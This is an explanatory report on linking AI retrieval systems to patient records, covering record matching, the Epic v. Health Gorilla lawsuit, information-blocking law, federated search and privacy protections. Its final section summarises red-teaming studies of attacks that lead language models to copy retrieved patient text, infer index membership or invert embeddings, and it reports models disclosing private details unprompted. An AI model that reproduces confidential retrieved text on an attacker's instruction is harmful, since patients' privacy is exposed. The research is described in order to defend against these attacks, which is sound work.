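In practice, matching errors are unlikely to be independent, because a changed surname can prevent a match at every institution. In the extreme case, where the same 10% of patients can't be matched at any of the three institutions, 90% of patients would have a full record and the rest would have no records from any of them. An average match rate would not show this, so a hospital should also check the rate among groups such as recently married women and people without a stable address.

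### What arrives after a successful match

Many records arrive as documents rather than separate fields. The usual format is the C-CDA, a structured file that combines readable text with coded data. Some C-CDAs contain complete lists of diagnoses and results, while others put the important details only in the text. A FHIR item can also be little more than a link to a PDF. If a heart scan report is a PDF, a request for the patient's ejection fraction (the share of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat) may return nothing, even though the number is in the report.

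Retrieval systems have an advantage over older software here because they can search the text of a document. But they first have to fetch and read the document, and a system that requests only structured FHIR items never does this. Scanned pages also need image reading like that used by Enda and colleagues in Hokkaido.

The same hospital admission can appear in the hospital's own record, in a summary sent to the family doctor and in a regional exchange. A system asked how many times the patient was admitted last year could count it three times. Comparing dates and original record numbers removes many duplicates, but a copied diagnosis may lack the date it was first recorded.

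Medicine lists from different institutions often disagree because they record different things. FHIR has separate resources for prescriptions, pharmacy dispensing and patients' own reports of what they take, but documents often combine them. One hospital may list a beta blocker by its brand name, a second by its generic name at another dose, and a third may record that the patient stopped taking it in June. Software can link the names through RxNorm, a standard US vocabulary for medicines, but it can't determine from the lists alone what the patient is currently taking.

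The most recent list can be out of date, because a clinic may have copied an old list into a new document. It is safer to show each entry with its source and date, mark any conflicts and ask the patient. How a missing or wrong entry affects a dose depends on the case, and the section on individual care covers this.

**Withheld records.** If the patient has refused consent, her methadone clinic's record will be missing. A pharmacy feed probably won't show the methadone either, because these clinics usually dispense it themselves. The other hospital may also withhold records under state law or at the patient's request, and it doesn't have to say so in its reply.

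An empty reply can therefore mean that no record exists, that the match failed, that the institution withheld the record or that its system was down. If the software can determine which of these happened, the cardiologist needs to know. A record-connected system should at least list the institutions it queried, those that replied and those that returned an error. It can then report "no heart scan found at the two hospitals that replied", which is much safer than "no previous heart scan".

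### Epic v. Health Gorilla

Once someone has joined a framework, they can pull a record with only basic details, such as the patient's name and address, according to The HIPAA Journal. The hospital that holds the record usually responds automatically and has little chance to check whether the requester is treating the patient. That check therefore depends largely on the implementer that let the requester in.

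On 13 January 2026, Epic, Trinity Health, UMass Memorial Health, Reid Health and the health IT provider OCHIN sued Health Gorilla and several of its clients in a federal court in California. Epic (2026) alleges that Health Gorilla enabled companies to improperly obtain and profit from nearly 300,000 patient records from organisations that use Epic, plus an unknown number from other organisations.

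The companies allegedly claimed to be treating patients, then marketed the patients' records to lawyers looking for people to join lawsuits. TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* recounts the allegations against one of them, RavillaMed, which offers to manage chronic illnesses. RavillaMed allegedly took more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, while sending back far fewer. Epic considers this imbalance a warning sign because a real provider creates records as it treats people.

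The complaint also alleges that some clients sent back documents with no clinical value to make it look as though they were providing care. The HIPAA Journal reports that Epic calls these documents "clinical camouflage". If that happened, a retrieval system could find one in a patient's chart, treat it as part of her history and cite it correctly.

Health Gorilla denies the claims, calling them "unfounded and wholly misleading" in a statement two weeks after the filing (Health Gorilla, 2026). It says it suspended the connections and began investigating when it learned of Epic's concerns. LlamaLab, another defendant, also denies misusing patient data and says it has never sold any.

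In February, Health Gorilla asked the court to dismiss the case. It called the lawsuit "an attack on interoperability" and argued that Epic should have used the dispute procedures in the frameworks' contracts, according to *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems* in Becker's Hospital Review. RavillaMed and LlamaLab filed a separate motion, according to Keeler (2026), *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, an article in a newsletter on health data exchange.

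The clearest evidence of misuse came from GuardDog Telehealth, one of Health Gorilla's clients. On 13 March, GuardDog and the plaintiffs filed an agreed judgment in which the company admitted that its plan to provide chronic care "did not happen". Instead, it had requested records through Carequality, saying they were for treatment, and given summaries of them to law firms. Healthcare Innovation's *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026) reports that the judgment permanently barred GuardDog from requesting records through either framework and gave it a week to delete those it had obtained. Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026) reported the ban later that month.

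GuardDog paid no damages and said it believed Health Gorilla knew what GuardDog was doing. Keeler points out that the statement doesn't bind the other defendants, though the plaintiffs could use it as evidence. Health Gorilla replied that GuardDog had never told it of any use other than treatment.

Days later the two companies issued a joint statement in which GuardDog's co-owner said that the patients had signed HIPAA authorisations and that the company's services "were for treatment purposes". That account is hard to reconcile with the judgment. Even if every patient had signed, an authorisation to release records for a legal claim does not make the request one for treatment, and hospitals answered automatically because the requests were labelled as treatment.

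Epic had accused another defendant, SelfRx, of retrieving more than 100,000 records, over a third of the total alleged. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Epic dropped those claims in June and that SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records. If that is true, someone retrieved records under SelfRx's name without its knowledge, which would be a failure to authenticate the requester as well as to verify the stated purpose.

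Patients have also sued, and on 7 August 2026 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation brought nine proposed class actions together before one judge in southern Florida. Some name Epic as a defendant, along with hospitals whose records Health Gorilla's clients requested. Trinity Health and Reid are therefore plaintiffs in one case and defendants in others, where patients accuse them of failing to protect the same kind of data. The panel said it intended to add Epic's own lawsuit to the group, subject to any objections.

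That order decides only where the cases will be handled before trial. The Sequoia Project is the nonprofit that coordinates TEFCA for HHS. Its undated case tracker, *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, lists the lawsuit as pending. It shows the injunction against GuardDog and the dismissal of SelfRx, but no ruling on the motions to dismiss. No court has found that Health Gorilla knowingly helped anyone misuse records.

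### When refusing a request is illegal

US law limits a hospital's freedom to respond to this case by refusing requesters it doesn't know. The Cures Act prohibits information blocking, which means any practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless another law requires the practice or an exception covers it. The prohibition applies to health care providers, developers of certified health software, and health information networks. Developers and networks face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Providers can lose some Medicare payments, but only if they knew the practice was unreasonable.

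HIPAA permits sharing records for treatment, and in many cases the information-blocking rules make that sharing expected. A hospital takes a legal risk if it withholds the heart scan report when it could lawfully send it and has no good reason not to.

The **privacy exception** protects some refusals, but not those based on a general dislike of AI companies. A hospital can withhold a record if a legal condition for sharing it has not been met, such as the written consent needed for the methadone clinic's notes. The hospital then needs a written policy or a documented reason for the individual decision. It can also honour a patient's request not to share. In both cases, it has to treat similar requests alike.

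False claims of treatment are harder to handle because the hospital has to decide before it knows whether a claim is true. If the requester isn't treating the patient and has no other legal ground, HIPAA forbids the disclosure, so refusing it isn't information blocking. But if the hospital refuses on suspicion alone and the requester turns out to be a small telehealth clinic with a real patient, the hospital has delayed care and may have broken the information-blocking rules. Epic complains that dishonest companies exploit this by describing scrutiny of their requests as information blocking.

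The rules also limit what the holder of a record can charge. The law firm King & Spalding explains that a fee cannot depend on what the requester stands to gain from the data, because such a fee goes beyond the reasonable cost of providing the data. An EHR company relying on the fees exception therefore can't demand a share of an AI company's revenue for access.

In December 2025, the HHS office responsible for health IT proposed changes to the information-blocking rules in a package called HTI-5. One change would have stated that access by autonomous AI counts as access under the rules. This could have made it harder for a hospital or EHR company to refuse a request on the grounds that software had made it. HHS issued a final rule in October 2026 but deferred the information-blocking changes. The package also covered AI transparency requirements, which matter more for how a hospital approves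 a tool.

The deferral leaves in place the existing definition, which describes access without mentioning who or what is requesting it. An AI company can therefore argue that the definition already covers software, but no rule yet expressly protects a company whose software collects records overnight with no clinician involved. This uncertainty matters little for a cardiologist who signs in and asks a question, because a person is plainly using the record.

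### Open access or tighter vetting

The argument for openness is that a patient's heart scan may be at another hospital, and every extra check can delay her report or keep out a clinic with a legitimate need for it. Small providers are the most at risk of being kept out. Epic cited RavillaMed's stock photographs and missing contact details as warning signs, but many genuine small practices have poor websites too.

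Epic also has a commercial reason to favour strict rules, because it sells software that could compete with products from companies requesting its customers' records. Texas is suing Epic for monopolistic conduct. It alleges that Epic's databases hold more than 325 million patient records, representing over 90% of US citizens, according to a case summary from the National Association of Attorneys General. Particle Health, a start-up that supplies health data, has also sued, accusing Epic of using its market share to crush competition in tools for insurers. A federal judge dismissed five of Particle's nine claims but let three antitrust claims and one about interference with a contract go ahead, according to Healthcare Dive.

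A particular check can be reasonable even if Epic has a commercial motive for it, because the requester may be fraudulent. An Epic spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit* said that the judge, in the same ruling, called the corrective plan Carequality had imposed on Particle "entirely reasonable".

Those who want tighter vetting point out that one dishonest member can reach patients' records at every hospital on the network, and that a court order to delete records can't erase what a law firm has already learned from them. Expelling a company may not be enough. Epic alleges that after Carequality banned the company Integritort in October 2024, Integritort's former chief executive co-founded Mammoth, which began requesting records through Health Gorilla. Epic also warns that hospitals may leave the frameworks if they can't trust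 claims that records are requested for treatment, which would harm the patients whom openness is supposed to help.

The 300,000 records in the lawsuit are only those that Epic and its partners say they found, and nobody knows how many false requests go unnoticed. The figure also can't be compared directly with the almost one billion exchanges a month, because it counts records rather than exchanges. GuardDog admitted that its predecessor had been supplying records to law firms since 2022, so this kind of use can continue for years before anyone stops it.

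The evidence favours tighter checks, as long as Epic and its competitors don't control them. Keeler argues that, if the allegations are true, lawsuits won't be enough and the networks will need significant technical changes. Tyler Giesting, a healthcare consultant interviewed by TechTarget, suggests a "trust-but-verify" approach.

A framework could let a new clinic join quickly, then compare the number of records it requests with the number of patients it appears to treat. Counting the documents it sends back would not be enough, since a dishonest company could send junk. The framework could also ask for proof of an appointment in a random sample of cases, and notify patients when an organisation they don't recognise opens their records. A cardiologist who is treating patients would pass these checks easily, unlike a company that requests 17,000 records in a month and has no patients.

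## Searching records at several institutions without pooling them

Federated retrieval lets several hospitals search their records together without copying them into one database. Each hospital searches its own charts and sends back only selected results. Some patient information still leaves each hospital, and the hospitals have to agree on who may search and why. Real hospitals have trained shared models across institutions, but the medical federated RAG experiments described here all used simulated sites with public data.

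### When one hospital's records are not enough

Exchange networks retrieve records for one known patient, such as a missing heart scan, but a doctor looking for similar cases doesn't know whose records to request. Suppose a hospital is treating a four-year-old with a metabolic disease that affects one child in 200,000. The hospital may never have seen another case, but ten large hospitals might have a dozen between them, with notes on which treatments failed.

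A company may also want to test one retrieval system at many sites, since a system that finds the right passages in one hospital's notes may miss them in another's. Each hospital can run the software on its own charts and return only the scores, so very little patient data leaves the hospital. Clinicians at each site have to write the test questions and correct answers, because outsiders can't read the charts, and this takes a lot of staff time.

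### What leaves each hospital

A federated search needs a coordinator, a server that sends out the question and collects the results. The table adds a local filtering step to the basic design in *C-FedRAG* (Addison, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an early system from the consultancy Deloitte and the chip company NVIDIA.

| Step | What happens | What leaves the site |
|---|---|---|
| Send the query | The coordinator forwards the doctor's question to all or some of the hospitals | The question, as text or as an embedding |
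| Search locally | Each hospital finds the closest passages in its own index | Nothing |
| Filter locally | The hospital removes names, writes a summary or blocks a passage | Nothing |
| Return results | The hospital sends its best matches to the coordinator | Passages, summaries or embeddings, usually with similarity scores |
| Merge and rank | The coordinator combines the lists and keeps the top few | Nothing more |
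| Generate the answer | A language model writes from the selected passages | The answer and any cited text, which go to the doctor |

A search query can reveal as much as its results. If it describes a four-year-old with a rare disease, every hospital that receives it learns about that child, even if the hospital has no similar case. Each hospital may also keep the query in a log.

The coordinator can limit how many hospitals see a question by sending it only to those most likely to help. In *Privacy-Aware Adaptive Client Selection for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shams Saryazd and Gandomi (2026) had each of ten simulated sites publish a summary of its index with random noise added, then used the summaries to choose three sites per question. This reduces the number of sites receiving each question by 70%, but the chosen sites still see the question, and the coordinator still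 sees the passages they return.

The test can't show whether querying fewer sites made the answers worse. The system scored 28.7% whether it queried three sites or all ten, while always picking option A would have scored 64.5%.

Merging the lists is harder than it looks. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each passage $d$ by its position in each hospital's list:

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_i \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}_i(d)}$$

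Reciprocal rank fusion works well when several search engines rank the same documents, because a passage that ranks highly in several lists rises to the top. Hospitals hold different charts, so each passage appears in only one list, and every hospital's best match gets the same score, 1/61, however relevant it is. In Shams Saryazd and Gandomi's full search, there were ten sites for eight places, and an arbitrary tie-breaking order excluded the same two sites every time. With real hospitals, an excluded site could hold the only useful case.

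A re-ranking model avoids the problem by comparing each passage directly with the question. When Addison and colleagues added one, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 65.4% on PubMedQA and from 76.1% to 79.6% on BioASQ, two sets of biomedical research questions. But the re-ranker works on the text of the passages, so the coordinator needs the very text that the hospitals would most like to withhold.

### Experiments with simulated hospitals

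In two later experiments, sites sent something intended to be safer than the original text. They sent de-identified summaries in *HyFedRAG* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and only embeddings in *Beyond Raw Context Transfer* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| Experiment | Simulated sites | Material searched | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addison and colleagues | 2 | PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and StatPearls, a medical reference | One pooled collection: 67.2% on PubMedQA, 74.6% on BioASQ | 65.4% and 79.6% |
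| Qian and colleagues | One per data format | 50,000 patient records from published case reports | Best earlier text search: 27.8% | 39.6% as text, 23.0% as tables, 9.8% as a knowledge graph |
| Peng and colleagues | 10 | PubMedQA's research abstracts | No retrieval: 54.0%; sending full text: 82.2% | 58.4% to 59.4% |

Addison and colleagues' result suggests that splitting a collection need not reduce accuracy much. The gain on BioASQ probably comes from the re-ranker, since the pooled baseline was a plain RAG system.

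The study by Qian and colleagues comes closest to the search for similar patients. Its percentages are mean reciprocal rank, which would be 100% if the first result were always a correct match and 50% if the first correct match always came second. The baseline score comes from a public leaderboard and may not be for the same 50,000 records. The comparison between formats is more useful because the underlying records were the same. Turning them into tables or a knowledge graph lost much of the detail that the search needed. A hospital that shares only structured fields could therefore appear to have no similar patients when its notes describe several.

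The privacy test is weak. A language model at each site wrote a summary, software masked the names and addresses, and GPT-4o scored the summaries as much more private than the unprotected text. Asking people to try to identify the patients would have been a far harder test.

Peng and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when a language model receives embeddings instead of text. A small network converts each retrieved embedding into a single token, the unit of text a language model processes, so an abstract of about 259 words shrinks to one token. This cut computation by 92%, but retrieval then raised accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 28 points with full text. The loss was smaller for questions about medical images, where accuracy was 49.6% without retrieval, 60.7% to 63.7% with embeddings and 71.3% with text.

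If institutions share only embeddings, a doctor has no passage to open and check. Embeddings aren't fully private either, since an attacker can sometimes recover text from them.

None of the three teams searched a hospital's own charts. Published case reports are edited accounts of unusual patients and lack the copied paragraphs and local abbreviations found in ordinary notes. Simulated sites have no access policies to reconcile and no staff who can refuse a request.

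### Federated learning shares models, not passages

Federated learning sounds similar but does a different job. Each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own records and sends back the changed weights. The coordinator averages them, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more data:

$$\theta = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{\sum_j n_j}\,\theta_m$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the set of weights from hospital $m$ and $n_m$ is its number of training examples. The hospitals repeat this for several rounds. The finished model can make predictions without further contact with the hospitals, but it can't retrieve a particular past patient's note. Federated retrieval can, but this requires sending some information about patients each time a doctor asks a question.

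The four members of the Cancer AI Alliance (Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins) already use federated learning. According to Dana-Farber, the alliance's projects use structured, de-identified data from more than a million patients. Fred Hutch (2026) reports that the alliance took a year to build the platform and is testing it with eight projects. In one, researchers at Fred Hutch will develop a model to predict which bone metastases need early radiation, then send it to the other centres. Each will train the model on about 70% of its own data and test it on the rest.

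The software was only part of that year's work. HIT Consultant (2025) attributes the speed to an intense focus on a single technical, legal and governance structure for all the members. The alliance also had financial and technical support from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. A group of small hospitals could not count on such support.

Another of the alliance's projects, a tool called DataVoyager, is closer to a federated search. It turns a plain-language question into code, runs the analysis and explains the result. In a demonstration, it compared survival on two lung cancer drugs, and the team produced the plot from all four centres' data. GeekWire's *Cancer AI Alliance says new tech platform will speed breakthroughs* reports that the tool does this without moving or exposing patient records. Two Fred Hutch researchers are now checking its answers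 against their own analyses.

For many questions about similar patients, statistics like these would be more useful than retrieved passages. A doctor choosing between two drugs needs to know how hundreds of patients did, and passages about eight of them could mislead. With a very rare disease, there may be only eight patients, and then the details in their notes matter more.

Evidence is stronger for federated learning than for federated retrieval. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* used health records from two centres and found that federated models performed comparably to models trained on pooled data. Hospitals with little data have the most to gain, because in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), models that a hospital trained alone became competitive after about 3,000 examples.

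Sharing weights carries its own risk. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* cites work in which shared updates exposed large parts of the training data.

### Secure processing environments

A secure processing environment does pool the records but stops users from taking them away. Researchers typically connect by remote desktop to a workspace that contains only the data for their project. The workspace has no open internet connection and blocks downloads. Software enters and results leave through a checkpoint, where staff look for anything that could identify a patient, such as a table cell with a count of two.

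Searching inside the environment sacrifices little accuracy, because the search can use the full text of whatever records the hospitals supply. But the language model must also run there, because a call to an outside service would send patient data out. The operator therefore needs suitable hardware and staff who can approve and install each new model.

Checking results is the larger burden for a RAG system. Staff can review a page of accuracy scores in minutes, but they would have to read every one of a thousand generated answers because any of them might quote a patient's chart. These environments therefore suit testing much better than answering doctors' daily questions.

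Every hospital still has to agree to hand over a copy of its records and trust one operator with it. In Europe, a permit may set the terms. A checkpoint cannot resolve a dispute about what the records should be used for, such as the one over Foresight.

### Confidential computing

Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to process it. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps a program's memory encrypted and isolated while the program runs, so the company operating the machine can't read the data. Before sending data, a hospital's software can request attestation, a cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and is running the approved program.

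In a federated search, the coordinator can run on this hardware, where it can read and re-rank the full passages without showing them to whoever runs the server. *Supercharging Federated Intelligence Retrieval* (Stripelis, Foley and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the software company Flower Labs. Its four simulated sites held PubMed, StatPearls, medical textbooks and Wikipedia.

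| How the system wrote its answer | PubMedQA | BioASQ | MedQA (exam questions) | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model on an ordinary processor | 32% | 81% | 39% | 43–44 seconds |
| Small model plus a draft answer from an outside AI service | 45% | 83% | 57% | 45–48 seconds |
| Large model on a confidential graphics chip | 47% | 82% | 78% | 25–26 seconds |

These differences mostly reflect model size and chip speed, but even 25 seconds is a long wait with a patient in the room. Stripelis and colleagues did not run the same model without the protection, so their experiment can't show how much the protection slowed it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites a small performance loss, within 7%, on NVIDIA's Hopper chips.

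The outside service in the second row also receives the question, which in practice may describe a patient.

Confidential hardware is much faster than purely cryptographic methods. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Architecture for Cross-Institutional Collaborative RAG*, report that a leading method, in which several computers calculate jointly on data none of them can read, takes several minutes to generate a single token with a mid-sized model. They propose scrambling the model's internal numbers with a secret matrix $\Phi$, chosen so that the products the model needs come out unchanged:

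$$(x_1\Phi)(x_2\Phi^{-\top})^{\top} = x_1x_2^{\top}$$

Another institution can then do the calculation without seeing the original numbers. Mao and colleagues found that their method lost almost no accuracy and ran up to 62 times as fast as existing secure methods. It needs at least three institutions with fast connections, and assumes that no two of them secretly work together. Hospitals could ban such cooperation by contract, but would have trouble detecting it.

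Hospitals shouldn't rely on the claim in *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) that confidential hardware protects data even from physical attacks. *Conditional Recall* lists attacks that have revealed secrets through timing and memory patterns, and Stripelis and colleagues say their system isn't meant to stop attacks of this kind.

The hardware also does not stop a doctor from searching without a legitimate reason. The hospitals still need a contract specifying who may search, which program is approved, and who checks each new version.

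### Synthetic records

Synthetic records describe invented patients. A hospital trains a generative model on real charts, then uses it to produce new ones with similar patterns of illness, tests and treatment. Developers can use the synthetic records to build software, train staff or check that two hospitals' systems connect, often without waiting for access to real charts.

Synthetic records are a poor substitute for real ones in a search for similar patients. A synthetic record of a child with a metabolic disease recovering on a certain drug doesn't describe a real recovery. The trade-off between privacy and accuracy is also worst for rare diseases, because a generator trained on three cases may copy them too closely, which exposes the real patients, or blend them into something no doctor would recognise.

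Statistical and clinical staff have to check the records for both faults. The hospital also needs permission to train the generator on the real charts. If several hospitals contribute, they have to agree on who may have the output and what counts as safe enough to release.

### Does federation solve the sharing problem?

Searching records without pooling them solves part of the data-sharing problem. Without a central copy, an attacker who breaks into the system coordinating the searches gets the passages passing through it and any logs, rather than every chart. Each hospital also keeps control of corrections to its own records and can leave by disconnecting its index.

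Searching records without pooling them mostly doesn't change the permissions hospitals need. If a doctor at one hospital sees a passage from a patient's record at another, the hospital that holds the record has disclosed it, just as if it had emailed the page, and needs a legal basis for doing so. The organization coordinating the search needs a contract if it handles identifiable data. A note about a rare disease may be identifiable even without a name.

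Verifying the purpose of a search is no easier here than on the exchange networks, where GuardDog obtained records by claiming to treat patients. Addison and colleagues do not resolve how to manage users' identities across institutions or how to spread each hospital's access rules through the network. Until the hospitals settle this, a nurse whose own hospital limits her to one ward's records might be able to search records at nine other hospitals.

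Qian and colleagues' results show that different data formats remain a problem, and federation adds a new one. A child treated at two hospitals will appear in both sets of results. Once each hospital has removed the names, the coordinator may not be able to tell that two encouraging cases involve the same child.

Search results can leak information even if nobody attacks the system. If a hospital in a small town reports one matching patient under age five, local people may know who it is. The usual remedy is to suppress small counts, such as those below ten, but that would block most searches for rare diseases, which are among the best reasons to search several hospitals at once. For these searches, hospitals probably have to ask families for consent or have their specialists contact each other before sharing any notes.

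Research on technical protections is still at an early stage. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found a gap between proposed and mature protections. Guan and colleagues reviewed 17 articles on such protections with healthcare in mind and found too little clinical validation. A group of hospitals starting now would do best to exchange test scores or large-group statistics first, for which the Cancer AI Alliance is a working example. It would be better to hold off on exchanging passages until a trial with real charts has shown that doing so helps.

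## Keeping patient information from leaking through the system

A hospital can best prevent leaks from an AI system connected to its records by checking, before each search, which charts the user may open, and then searching only one patient's chart. The hospital can't rely on the language model to withhold retrieved text. In tests published in 2026, the most successful attacks got GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to copy out retrieved text almost every time. The documented leaks in health care have had more ordinary causes, such as an old calendar invitation and a stolen password.

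### Where patient information sits

When a cardiologist asks about a patient's last heart scan, information from her chart can end up in as many as six places.

| Place | What it holds | Who could wrongly see it |
|---|---|---|
| Source chart | The full record | An employee with no reason to open it; an outsider with a stolen login |
| Index | Copied passages, often from many charts | Another patient or an employee, if the search ignores permissions; anyone who steals the database |
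| Embeddings | Numbers that software can sometimes turn back into text | The company that computes or stores them; anyone who steals them |
| Prompt | The question and the retrieved passages | The model's vendor |
| Logs | Past questions, passages and answers | The vendor's support staff; hospital staff who could not open the chart itself |
| Answer | A summary of the chart | Another patient, if the system mixes up two charts; anyone who receives a forwarded copy |

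Bodea and colleagues sort leaks by where they begin, because a protection has to act at that point. For example, a hospital can't remove names before it builds the index if the search needs them to find the right passages. It then has to remove them later, from the retrieved text or the answer.

A safeguard at one stage of a RAG system may not protect patient information at the next. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 118 papers on RAG defences and noted that encrypting the embeddings does not stop a model from quoting the retrieved passages to a user. Only 21 of the papers mainly measured whether protected text reached a user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. A vendor that cites research on "protecting" an index may therefore be citing a study that mainly measured something other than these leaks.

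The most likely leak also depends on who uses the system. The clinicians who use Stanford's and Duke's systems can already open the chart, so they gain little by tricking the model into quoting it. A patient chatbot that searched one index of everyone's charts would be far more exposed, because any patient could try to extract other patients' records.

### Getting text out of the index

In February 2024, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues ran an influential early test, described in *The Good and The Bad*. They built an index of 200,000 doctor–patient dialogues and sent 250 queries designed to make the model repeat retrieved text. For half of the queries, GPT-3.5 produced text that closely resembled the stored dialogues. When the queries asked about particular diseases, it copied at least 20 tokens (roughly 15 words) exactly in 183 of 250 cases.

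*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) tested the same attack and five others on 14 models. The table compares results for the 2024 attack.

| Model | Text in the index | Queries that produced a close copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, tested in 2024 | Doctor–patient dialogues | 50% |
| o4-mini, tested in 2026 | Medical literature | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, tested in 2026 | Medical literature | 98% |
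| GPT-5.1, tested in 2026 | Medical literature | 100% |

The two teams used different texts and slightly different measures of copying, so the table doesn't show exactly how much worse the problem has become. But the problem clearly persists in newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better tend to leak more, which makes sense because the attack is an instruction.

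Results also varied widely between attacks. Another method got GPT-5.1 to copy medical text in only 9.5% of queries, so one failed attack on a hospital's system is weak evidence that other attacks would fail. Neither team tested its attack on a hospital's patient records.

Several defences try to stop the copying itself. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them, using GPT-4o and other older models on material that included doctor–patient dialogues. Screening queries for suspicious intent blocked most attacks but missed one that used ordinary-looking questions. Requiring a close match between query and passage reduced extraction to almost nothing, but it also made the search miss useful passages. Asking the model to summarise reduced copying in these tests, whereas *RAG-CT* (2026) reports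 that summarising and rephrasing only marginally reduced leaks of personal details.

A filter that stops a model from copying protected text can still let the facts through. Liu and colleagues tested one that removes any run of eight words matching a protected document. Models copied long passages in 64% to 89% of cases without the filter and in none with it. Even with the filter, an attacker who could adapt over three queries recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. The test documents were Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, but the same problem applies to a patient's chart, where a reworded sentence about methadone reveals as much as the original.

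Published defences probably look stronger than they are. Of the 118 papers that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 108 reported that their method improved protection. However, 51 allowed the attacker only one query, and developers had nearly always tested their own defences.

### Answers that reveal more than they need to

In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reveal private details when answering ordinary clinical questions. They added invented sensitive facts, such as homelessness or depression, to published case reports and wrote questions that a model could answer better by using those facts. Gemini 3 Flash revealed at least one added fact in 98.4% of its answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 89.0% and GPT-5-nano in 70.2%. Telling the models to protect privacy lowered these rates to 93.2%, 61.4% and 54.6%.

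An automated judge produced these figures, and it seems to have overcounted leaks. It found leaks in 63.7% of a sample of answers from seven models, while human raters found them in 47.3%.

Many answers that the benchmark counts as leaks would be useful to a clinician treating the patient. In its main example, a patient who needs refrigerated injections is living in a car. An answer that mentions the car counts as a leak, and the preferred answer recommends "proper medication storage". But a nurse planning the discharge needs to know about the car. Mentioning it in a letter to the patient's employer would be a real leak, so the benchmark is a better guide to documents that leave the care team than to answers for clinicians within it.

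For those documents, limiting the length of answers reduces leaks with little loss of usefulness. Limiting GPT-5-nano to 100 words cut the share of answers with a leak from 54.6% to 14.8%, while its usefulness score fell from 4.88 to 4.53 out of 5. However, a shorter answer has less room for things the reader needs, and readers already have trouble noticing omissions.

### Finding out who is in the index

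In a membership inference attack, the attacker only tries to learn whether a certain person's record is in the index. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that a system tends to answer more accurately and consistently when its index contains the document being asked about, and an attacker can measure the difference.

An attacker who finds someone in a hospital's general index learns only that the person was a patient there, but finding them in HemaGuide's index of blood cancer cases would reveal a probable diagnosis.

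Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 system in which an attack correctly judged whether a record was in the index 70.2% of the time. That fell to 53.6% after the developers added random noise to the way the index groups documents. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if half the tested records were in the index. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes an attack that needs only five queries, but tests it on public research collections. Hospital notes may be harder to tell apart, because thousands of patients have similar notes about the same common illnesses.

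### Turning embeddings back into text

An attacker who steals embeddings can train or download software that tries to reconstruct the original passages. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which the reconstructed text scored 83 out of 100 for overlap with the original. Encrypting the embeddings while keeping them searchable lowered the score to 12. A newer language model doesn't prevent the attack, because the attack targets the embeddings.

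In a 2026 experiment, however, an off-the-shelf tool recovered almost nothing from embeddings of clinical notes, scoring 0.009 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Liu and colleagues attribute the low score to the tool's trouble with medical language. A tool trained on clinical notes might do much better, so the result doesn't show that hospitals' embeddings are safe.

Deleted records can also leak, because some databases mark a deleted embedding as removed but keep it until someone rebuilds the index. The same experiment showed that an attacker can still reconstruct text from these embeddings. A hospital that promises to erase a patient's data therefore has to rebuild the index as well as delete the record.

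### Checking permission before the search

Search software ranks passages by relevance, which has nothing to do with who may read them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, express the missing condition as a formula. For a question $q$ from user $u$, a search of collection $D$ should return only

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \ \text{ and } \ P(u,d) = \text{permit}\}$$

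Here $\theta$ is the minimum relevance, and $P$ is the policy that determines whether this user may see document $d$. Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, tested a search system shared by several organisations. They found that 98% to 100% of test queries returned another organisation's data without the permission check, and none did with it.

The system can check a user's permissions before or after it searches the database. Checking afterwards is easier to build, but the search has by then retrieved passages that the user is not allowed to see, and only the filter keeps them from the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this design "insufficient alone". Liu and colleagues cite a test in which filtering after the search exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries.

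*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports a better result for late filters. Without any check, 82% of 100,000 prompts contained something the user was not allowed to see. Checking before ranking reduced this to zero, and so did a late filter, though a late filter works only as long as it never fails.

Filtering by permission after the search can also remove too much. If a hospital's index holds a million charts and the search returns the ten closest passages, all ten may come from other patients. The filter then removes them all, and the cardiologist gets no answer even though the scan report is in the index. Checking permissions before the search avoids this problem, and in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* it found more of the permitted items than an unrestricted search did.

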